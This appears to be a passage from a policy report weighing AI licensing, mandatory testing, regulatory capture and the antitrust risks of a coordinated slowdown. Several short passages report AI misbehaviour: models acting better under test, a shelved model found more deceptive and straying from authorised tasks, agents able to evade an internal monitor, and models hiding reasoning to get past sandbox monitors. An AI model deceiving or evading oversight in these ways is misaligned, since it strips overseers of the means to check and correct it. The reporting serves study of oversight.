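Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that governments could not enforce it, because an unenforceable rule would not keep competitors out. Both claims can be true only if honest companies obey the law and criminals do not. In that case, licensing would still reduce the number of people with access to dangerous models, though the remaining unlicensed users would be worse behaved on average.

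### What tests can miss

In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ibrahim (2026) asked why anyone should assume that regulators can measure catastrophic risk if even AI companies struggle to do it.

AI companies struggle to tell in advance which models are dangerous, and Carpenter and Ezell explain some of the reasons. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, but testers can only try attacks they have thought of. In the same way, regulators ran stress tests on the American mortgage giants before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, which makes its score meaningless, or it may behave better during tests than it does afterwards.

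Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given it too little time or the wrong tools. A licence would treat the failure as evidence of safety.

Even a correct assessment may become outdated, because developers often update their models to fix faults or keep up with changing conditions, and an update can introduce new risks. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is so large that the developer should have to apply again. The Food and Drug Administration has begun to answer this for medical devices that contain AI, with plans that let one approval cover specified later changes. Specifying changes in advance is easier for a program that analyzes X-rays than for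 a frontier model, whose developers may not be able to predict what an update will change.

But Ibrahim's question conflates two kinds of measurement. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Testing whether it can perform a particular dangerous task is difficult but possible, and companies already make decisions on that basis. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

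Both sides can cite this decision. An opponent of licensing can say that OpenAI tested the model, found the problem and held it back without any law requiring it. A supporter can reply that the tests evidently measure something, so an agency could require them, and that the public can't know which companies ignored similar results. I find the supporter's point a little stronger, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to read a doubtful result favourably. A regulator with less to gain from the release could be useful even if it were no better at measuring than the company.

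### Staff, speed and the "DMV for AI"

In 2023 the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Pausing AI development would be a mistake. Congress shouldn’t meddle* argued that the government did not know enough about AI to regulate it. It criticized senators for repeatedly comparing AI with social media, and warned that rules could be out of date by the end of the month. It called for Congress to pause its own work on AI for at least a year. Leicht and Singer (2026) raise a similar concern in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observing that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's capabilities.

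David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, gave the argument its best-known form in August 2026. Kahn reports that Sacks said a regulatory agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. Models would queue for testing and approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the economy, because so many industries would use it.

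The Food and Drug Administration's record gives some support to the fear. According to figures that Guha and colleagues cite, its median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence. Even ten months would be far too slow for frontier AI. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

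The comparison with a motor-vehicle office is less convincing, because those offices serve millions of drivers and only a few companies build frontier models. An agency can also process many AI applications when it knows what to look for. The Food and Drug Administration approved 221 medical devices containing AI in 2023, though these were much simpler products. A queue would be likely if the law covered every model above a low compute threshold and treated each update as a new model.

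A legislature could also set a deadline, perhaps the 21 days in Senator Warner's bill, and let the developer release the model after that unless officials have found a specific danger. No queue could then form, but the scheme would be mandatory testing rather than licensing.

Staffing is harder to solve by drafting. An agency would need people able to set criteria, examine models and catch evaders, and AI companies compete for the same people. A new central agency would also duplicate knowledge that existing ones have of medicine, aviation or banking. Guha and colleagues compared licensing with three alternatives and found drawbacks in all of them:

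- Disclosure can require information that nobody is able to collect.
- Registration may use criteria that do not track risk, and can burden the independent researchers who find many of the faults.
- Auditing can work well, but it is expensive, and it needs agreed criteria and auditors who do not depend on the companies they audit.

Licensing has most of the same problems, and mistakes are more serious because a refusal keeps the product off the market. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI research summary, recommends incident reports and outside audits under government oversight. These would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff.

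### What drug approval needs in order to work

Supporters reply that other dangerous industries have faced all these difficulties and that licensing works there. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, cites the American drug and aircraft regulators as successes. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which notes that licences are also common in power generation and banking. Fortune (2023) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked a festival audience that year whether they would like to board an untested plane.

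Carpenter and Ezell examined the drug comparison in the most detail. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a long history of the Food and Drug Administration. They define approval regulation as required tests combined with a veto. Companies have a reason to test thoroughly because the regulator can refuse approval, and the regulator can base its decision on the results. They then list the conditions that make this possible for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

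| What approval needs | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined product | A particular molecule | A model whose risks can change with further training or new tools |
| Developers the regulator can identify | Patents and trial records reveal them | A few leading companies, but perhaps many more as costs fall |
| Tests that measure the danger | Doctors know to look for harms such as liver damage, and large trials show how often they occur | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
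| Tests the regulator can observe | Companies register human trials before they begin | Developers document their tests inconsistently and have reasons to share little |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors mostly use approved products | Large training runs are visible to data-centre owners, but foreign or smaller ones may escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of good risk measures. Even drug regulators have trouble enforcing their demands. Five years after the drug approvals of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

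But the two explicitly deny that their argument proves approval is impossible. The conditions did not exist for drugs at first either. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act let officials act against a medicine only once it was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment. Officials tested it in 1916, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and fined him $20. Congress did not require safety review before sale until 1938, after a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. It did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Meanwhile, pharmacologists and statisticians developed the methods that the regulator now relies on.

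The FDA also helped to create the evidence it used. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The best reply to Ibrahim is that if companies can't measure catastrophic risk, it may be partly because they can sell their models without measuring it.

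Aviation has a similar history. Britain certified the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, and in 1954 two broke up in the air. Investigators found that repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the fuselage, a danger the certification tests had not revealed. Manufacturers and regulators then changed how they designed and tested aircraft. The tests Russell had in mind keep passengers safe today partly because of what people learned from earlier crashes.

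The history supports licensing in the long run more than in the near future. Drug and aircraft regulators learned from disasters that killed tens or hundreds of people. Carpenter and Ezell recommend that AI regulators also learn gradually, starting with lighter rules such as incident reporting, but they concede that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. Learning over decades is too slow for anyone who fears such a disaster within a few years, but without that fear there is little reason to hurry into licensing before the tests are ready.

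Kahn's reply to Sacks cites restaurants, cars and nuclear material. These industries show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they are weaker evidence that a regulator can tell in advance which AI models are dangerous. Nobody knows the effects of frontier models as well as a health inspector knows what spoiled food does to people.

### An informal licence and the outside testers

The United States had something close to a trial of licensing in 2026. Trump signed an executive order creating some vetting for AI companies. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* quotes Politico calling the order "messy, muted" and less ambitious than critics of Silicon Valley had hoped. Evaluation was officially voluntary. But in June, after Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them,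 including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards.

The Cato Institute called the result a "licensing system in disguise" and complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but it conceded that the Food and Drug Administration must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. The episode is good evidence that officials will block models without a standard if the law gives them the means. The White House did not try a system with published criteria, so the episode is weak evidence about how one would work.

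Outside testers have a more encouraging record. Two researchers, from the non-profit METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also reported that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

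Two outsiders with good access found gaps in OpenAI's safeguards within weeks. This undercuts the idea that only developers can understand their systems, and a three-week review would not delay a release by much. But finding gaps is easier than establishing that a model is safe, which a regulator would have to do before granting a licence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given independent evaluators longer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for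 delays.

American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and banks must admit them. AI companies, by contrast, invite their evaluators and negotiate the terms. METR appears on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do the work. A law could make access compulsory fairly quickly, but training enough evaluators would take longer.

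### Why both sides cite the same finding

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that oversight is getting more difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. No other method can yet fully replace this. But newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked, they are better at controlling what the written reasoning shows. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that testers use, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

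An opponent of licensing would see this as confirmation that the scheme would fail. If one of the best-equipped public testing bodies is becoming less able to tell what models are doing, a new American agency would probably do no better. The agency would be certifying something it could not check, and customers might take fewer precautions because they trusted the licence.

Supporters of regulation treat weak oversight as a reason to act sooner. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already made this case in September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They argued that digital infrastructure and other essential systems are at risk if researchers cannot reliably control their models. On this view, a company shouldn't release a model if it can't tell whether the model is safe.

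The two sides agree about the evidence but disagree about who should bear the risk when no one knows whether a model is dangerous, which is the same dispute as the one over the burden of proof. The difficulty of identifying dangerous models in advance is most damaging to the case for licensing and mandatory testing. It matters less to a liability rule or a pause, since neither requires regulators to make that judgment. AI regulators also seem less likely to improve their tests gradually, as drug regulators did. Drug regulators had decades to improve their tests for liver damage, and livers didn't change in that time, whereas AI models are changing in ways that make the existing tests less reliable.

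## Would licensing or a joint slowdown protect the largest AI companies?

A licensing agency would control who could sell AI models, even if it could not recognise the dangerous ones. Critics think the largest AI companies would benefit, because they can afford the approval process and many smaller competitors can't. This is the fear of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape regulation for their own benefit. Some also suspect that rival companies that talk of slowing down together for safety are forming a cartel.

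### Bootleggers and Baptists

The theory of capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually seek regulation rather than having it forced on them, because the state can give them things they could not get in a free market, above all control over who may enter. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

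This happens because each company gains much more from a rule that limits competition than each customer loses. Suppose a rule keeps out new airlines and raises fares by $5 for 20 million passengers a year. Hardly any passenger will lobby Congress over $5. But if ten airlines share the resulting $100 million, each has good reason to hire lobbyists to protect the rule.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers benefited from the same bans because they could sell to customers while the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that made the bootleggers money, and the two groups did not need to conspire.

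The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The Baptists were people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-weight models. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

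He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks then grew much larger. Banking is a less clear example than he suggested. Very few new banks opened in the United States after 2010, as the capture argument would predict, but the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016) that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least 75 per cent of the fall in new banks without any change in regulation.

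### How a licence could keep competitors out

For AI, the argument is that testing a model, documenting the results and answering an agency's questions may cost about the same whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. A large company can spread that cost over all its customers, while a small one has to raise its prices or find more investment. Some small companies will give up and rent a model from a larger company instead. The companies that remain face less competition and can charge more, which gives them the money and the motive to lobby for a stricter licence. Officials will tend to listen because these companies employ many of the people who understand the technology.

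In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (July 2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, compared the testing proposal from Anthropic's Amodei to an approval process that brand-name drug companies had designed to be so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. He argued that only wealthy companies could pay for independent tests and that a ten-person start-up could not staff the compliance work. He also expected limits on open-weight models to push users of those models to pay for access to models from companies such as Anthropic.

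The Cato Institute claimed in September that a pause would help the dominant firms, and the host of a Cato Institute podcast asked whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without "protecting the largest existing companies". Huddleston and DeHaven, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, worry less that the government will pick the wrong winner than that it will gain the power to pick one at all. The events of June 2026 fit their argument better than Miller's, because Anthropic had to shut down its models when the White House used export controls as an informal licence.

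The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* cites India's "License Raj" as a precedent. Companies needed government permission to build or expand factories, and the article argues that big businesses hired lawyers, cultivated friends in government and turned licences into a competitive advantage. This is a fair warning about licences that officials ration, as India's did. Its planners were trying to control how much of each product the country made, so a licence for one company could leave less room for another. An AI agency could instead approve every model that passed its tests. The same article accepts guardrails for "the largest frontier models", which is close to what Anthropic proposes.

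### The same bill for a start-up and a giant

Suppose a company called Acme and its small rival have identical models, and both compete with a frontier company that earns $20 billion. Complying with a new law would cost each of the three companies $20 million a year.

| Company | AI revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with Anthropic's proposed exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rival | $50 million | 40% | Nothing |
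| Acme | $800 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Frontier company | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the law could put the small rival out of business but would barely affect the frontier company. If the law exempts companies that earn less than $500 million and spend less than $1 billion on research, the small rival gains a $20 million advantage over the other two companies.

Acme does worst under the exemption. It pays 25 times as large a share of its revenue as the frontier company does, although it is probably the more serious competitor. An exemption therefore protects start-ups better than it protects the medium-sized companies that might soon catch up with the leaders. It also gives a company earning $499 million a reason to hesitate before growing, but the cost at that size is about 4 per cent of revenue, so few companies would turn down much business to avoid it.

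Waiting for a licence could hurt the small rival more than the cost of obtaining one. If approval took six months, the rival would spend half of its $300 million annual research budget with no new product to sell, while the frontier company could rely on sales of its existing models. This problem applies much more to licensing than to mandatory testing.

Compliance costs vary a lot. The newsletter From the New World cites an estimate by an analyst named Rinehart that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, or about 28 weeks of full-time work for one person. That would be a serious burden for a ten-person company but a trivial one for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

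### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He denied that the choice is between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and a free market that distributes it. Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley treats regulation as just another name for capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as formal courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

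His more specific claim was that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. He gave several examples:

- California's SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, exempted companies below set levels of revenue or training cost.
- The federal tests that Anthropic supports are more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones.
- Anthropic's preferred form of slowdown would limit only the very best models and leave companies free to catch up, including those that release open-weight models.

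The first example is slightly wrong, because SB 53 still requires any developer above its compute threshold to do some things, such as report incidents. But the reply mostly refutes Miller's point about the ten-person start-up, which Anthropic's framework would exempt. Miller may have missed the exemption because Amodei's June essay mentioned only a compute threshold, and the financial test was in the framework Anthropic published alongside it.

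Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because companies with more computing power can build better models. If he is right, leaving the industry unregulated would not keep it open to newcomers. Regulation would not necessarily do better, since a bad rule could add to the leaders' existing advantage.

### Exemptions and open-weight models

A later Congress could lower the revenue limit for the exemption after an accident at a small company. There would be a reasonable argument for doing so, because the small rival's model is as capable as Acme's and could do as much harm. An exemption based on revenue protects competition by leaving some dangerous models unexamined, and anyone who takes the danger seriously will be under pressure to have those models examined too. Large companies would have a commercial reason to support them.

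The exemption could also weaken if the limit stays at $500 million while prices rise and the AI market grows, because the law would gradually cover companies that are small by industry standards. Legislators could index the limit to inflation, or cover only companies above a certain share of total AI spending.

Open-weight models are a harder problem. Amodei supports federal testing of these models as they approach the frontier, and some of their developers are too large for any exemption. Under the fullest version of Anthropic's framework, an agency could restrict a model already in use, but the developer of an open-weight model could not carry out that order once people had downloaded the model. It might be safest for the developer not to release the parameters.

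This would also affect start-ups that the law doesn't cover. Many small companies adapt a free open-weight model rather than train their own. If the developer of that model stops releasing new ones, these companies must use an older one or pay a larger company for access to its model. Miller's claim that regulation would send customers to companies like Anthropic is more convincing here than his claim about compliance staff. But the strength of the objection depends on how dangerous the open models are. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, preventing a competitor from benefiting would be a poor reason to release it.

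### Did the large companies ask for these rules?

The largest companies' record of supporting regulation is mixed at best, though they should have welcomed it if they expected it to protect them. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023, but *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support, which the AI Now Institute described as waffling. OpenAI's president has since helped fund an election campaign against strict AI laws.

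This is bad evidence for the theory that large companies want strict licensing to shut out competitors. It fits a different kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to keep rules weak. The modest state laws that mirrored what companies already did also fit that pattern.

The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies. Someone who fears that rules will protect the incumbents from competition will want fewer rules, but someone who fears weak rules will want the government to act more independently of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the second view. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei's openness to a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a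 private body funded by the brokerage firms it supervises, gives this worry some support. So does his company's unusual position, since a chief executive can sincerely support regulation and still profit from it.

### What happened in other regulated industries

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a useful test of how regulation affects competition because it took effect for almost everyone at once, in May 2018. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for visitors from the European Union. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became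 17 per cent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to other suppliers.

The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration remained higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most. The privacy law also covered suppliers of every size, whereas Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers. Customers would probably still react to an AI law as they did to the privacy law. A hospital unsure what the AI law requires may choose a well-known company over a start-up, even if the start-up is exempt.

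*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found a more worrying effect on new products. The researchers examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. But nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so the researchers argued that the fall in new apps had also deprived people of some very good ones. They estimated that in the long run the benefit to users would fall by about a third.

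These numbers do not apply directly to frontier AI. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so even a modest legal cost may stop the project. Training a frontier model is already so expensive that the same legal cost would deter far fewer people. The study is a better guide to what might happen to small companies that build products on top of AI models, if a law required approval for those products too. The data-centre moratorium's sponsors want federal approval of AI products, which could have that effect.

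Medical devices provide closer evidence, because companies need approval before they can sell the riskiest ones. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first device of a new type with the devices that followed it. The first device spent 34 per cent longer in approval, a difference of about 7.2 months. Stern estimated that such a delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to introduce the first device of a type, as one would expect if they found the delay harder to afford.

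This result supports only part of the capture argument. It suggests that a licence would discourage small companies from trying something new, but also that approval is slowest for whoever goes first. In AI, a leading company is usually the first to reach a new level of ability, and its followers might get through more quickly. Stern also found that approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, and fell considerably once the regulator had published clear guidelines. An AI licensing agency with no settled tests would start in the worst position, because it would have no such guidelines and nearly every frontier model would be the first of its kind.

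In *Regulating the Innovators* (2022), Parker Rogers studied the effect of removing requirements for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes by risk, and it has sometimes moved a type of device to a less strict class. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that stayed in their class. After the change, companies produced more and better inventions, more companies entered the market, and prices fell for medical procedures that used the devices. Small and inexperienced companies increased their inventions the most.

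Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths and serious injuries from defective devices, and for some types the rate of harm fell. He argues that companies took more care because they were easier to sue. Federal approval of the riskiest devices shields manufacturers from many lawsuits under state law, and they lose that protection when a device moves to a lower class. An AI licence that came with similar protection would therefore weaken liability, one of the main alternatives to licensing.

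However, the agency relaxed the rules for types of device it had come to understand well, so their safety afterwards is weak evidence about new ones. When a faulty device injures patients, their lawyers can also identify the manufacturer, and the damages are usually small enough for the company to pay. Rogers's findings on entry and prices probably apply to AI better than his findings on safety do.

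### Would a pause help the leaders?

In September, NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported the same concern about a pause. Critics told Allyn that a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as others were trying to catch up.

Whether a pause would protect the largest AI companies depends on who has to stop. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its closest rival. If it alone pauses for six months, the rival catches up. If both must stop, as they would under the Sanders-Casar bill, the leader keeps its six-month lead. Meanwhile, it may also sell a better model than its rival's and save the money it would have spent on training.

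The data-centre moratorium would be even better for companies that already own large data centres. Nobody could build competing ones, so the existing sites would become more valuable. A start-up that needed computing power would have to rent it from the owners, some of whom would also be its competitors. Yandle's theory applies even though Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, the Baptists in this case, do not intend this result.

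Amodei's version would protect the leading companies least, but his statements about its commercial effects seem to conflict. He told Baker that slowing only the best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". A few weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both can be true if he meant that the leading companies would not lose ground to one another. They would still lose ground to the companies behind them, unless the common standards slowed those companies too.

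### Why an agreed slowdown looks like a cartel

Companies could slow down without a law, but they are reluctant to do it alone. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a petition urging Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said no lab could slow down by itself because of competitive pressure. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

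An agreement between AI companies to pause development could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, whatever the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are one of these kinds, and that a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

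Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, tested this against a detailed proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a company tests its model for dangerous abilities. If the model fails, the company stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once someone has found a way to make such models safe enough. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

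- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failure still halts another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it automatically.

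An effective pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 a professional engineering society that forbade its members to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But he doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out when the company risked paying triple damages if it lost.

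Antitrust law has some reason to be strict, because competitors can all save money by agreeing not to improve their products too quickly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and they settled the case without a trial. That agreement allegedly held back a technology that protected the public, whereas an AI pause is supposed to hold back a dangerous one. A court would have to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

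### The request for a waiver

Amodei's September essay acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Permission to agree on release dates could raise prices far more than permission to share test results, which would have little effect on them.

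The administration's response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, noted that the companies were asking for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. He said the regulations would be "barriers to entry" and everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination. According to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Sacks also rejected a waiver. Critics of corporate power reached the same conclusion, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

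Ferguson's suspicion is a reasonable starting point. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an antitrust exemption could then let the existing companies stop competing with each other. But he treats all regulations as barriers to entry, and a rule that exempts small companies doesn't keep them out.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged agreement harmed paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

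The evidence is unusual because nearly all of it is public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and that the subscribers do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' favourable replies as acceptance. Two days after Amodei wrote that a waiver would be necessary, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The subscribers argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew about the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

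The subscribers will probably struggle to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by competitors. Several executives can say in public that AI should slow down without promising each other anything. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers, but how much it helps depends largely on what the companies were working on. Joint research into safer models would be much easier to defend than a shared timetable for releases.

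Even a weak lawsuit could discourage cooperation, since the companies must pay to defend themselves and may have to hand over internal documents. An executive who asks openly whether a plan is legal also risks having the question used as evidence, so a company may decide not to ask, or not to cooperate.

### Guidance, an exemption or a law

AI companies can already cooperate in some ways with fairly little antitrust risk. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Companies can also register joint research projects under a 1984 federal law, which Congress later extended, and then owe only actual rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. The law would not protect a promise to stop other research, so it is of little use for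 a pause.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many there were, so their views are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. Nearly all opposed a special antitrust exemption from Congress, and the most common view was that guidance from the existing agencies would help. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the companies had shown that they could not be trusted to protect the public, and wanted binding rules for frontier AI instead of an exemption.

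The guidance could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Felstead had proposed something similar in Lawfare in March, asking the agencies to say that they would apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. Such guidance would be quick to issue, and officials could change it as the technology changed. But neither kind would bind state attorneys general or prevent a private lawsuit like the one the four subscribers brought. Guidance could reassure companies that want to share test results, but a joint pause would still carry a large risk for the companies involved.

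Felstead would prefer to impose a pause by statute, requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified levels of ability. A company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Officials rather than the companies would also decide when to stop and resume, which would make it harder for the companies to use safety as cover for a cartel.

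The companies could still try to influence how Congress wrote the statute. Antitrust laws forbid a private pact, but the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would harm their rivals. The companies could therefore seek the same protection from Congress without violating those laws.

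## What would a pause cost, and could it make AI less safe?

Congress could spare the companies an antitrust lawsuit by ordering a pause itself, but everyone else would still wait longer for whatever the paused models would have produced. Opponents object to this delay, and many also argue that a pause would leave the world in more danger from AI. The two objections need separate answers, because the value of what a pause delays doesn't determine whether the pause makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

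Londoño lists gains that a pause would delay, including medical breakthroughs, new businesses, better public services and higher farm yields. His main example is a Stanford team that used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind, so doctors might one day use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

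Scientists did this with existing AI, which they could still use during a pause. Many scientific models are also far too small for the proposed laws to cover. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the computing power at which the Sanders-Casar pause would apply. A pause would sacrifice what the next frontier models would have done, which is much harder to estimate.

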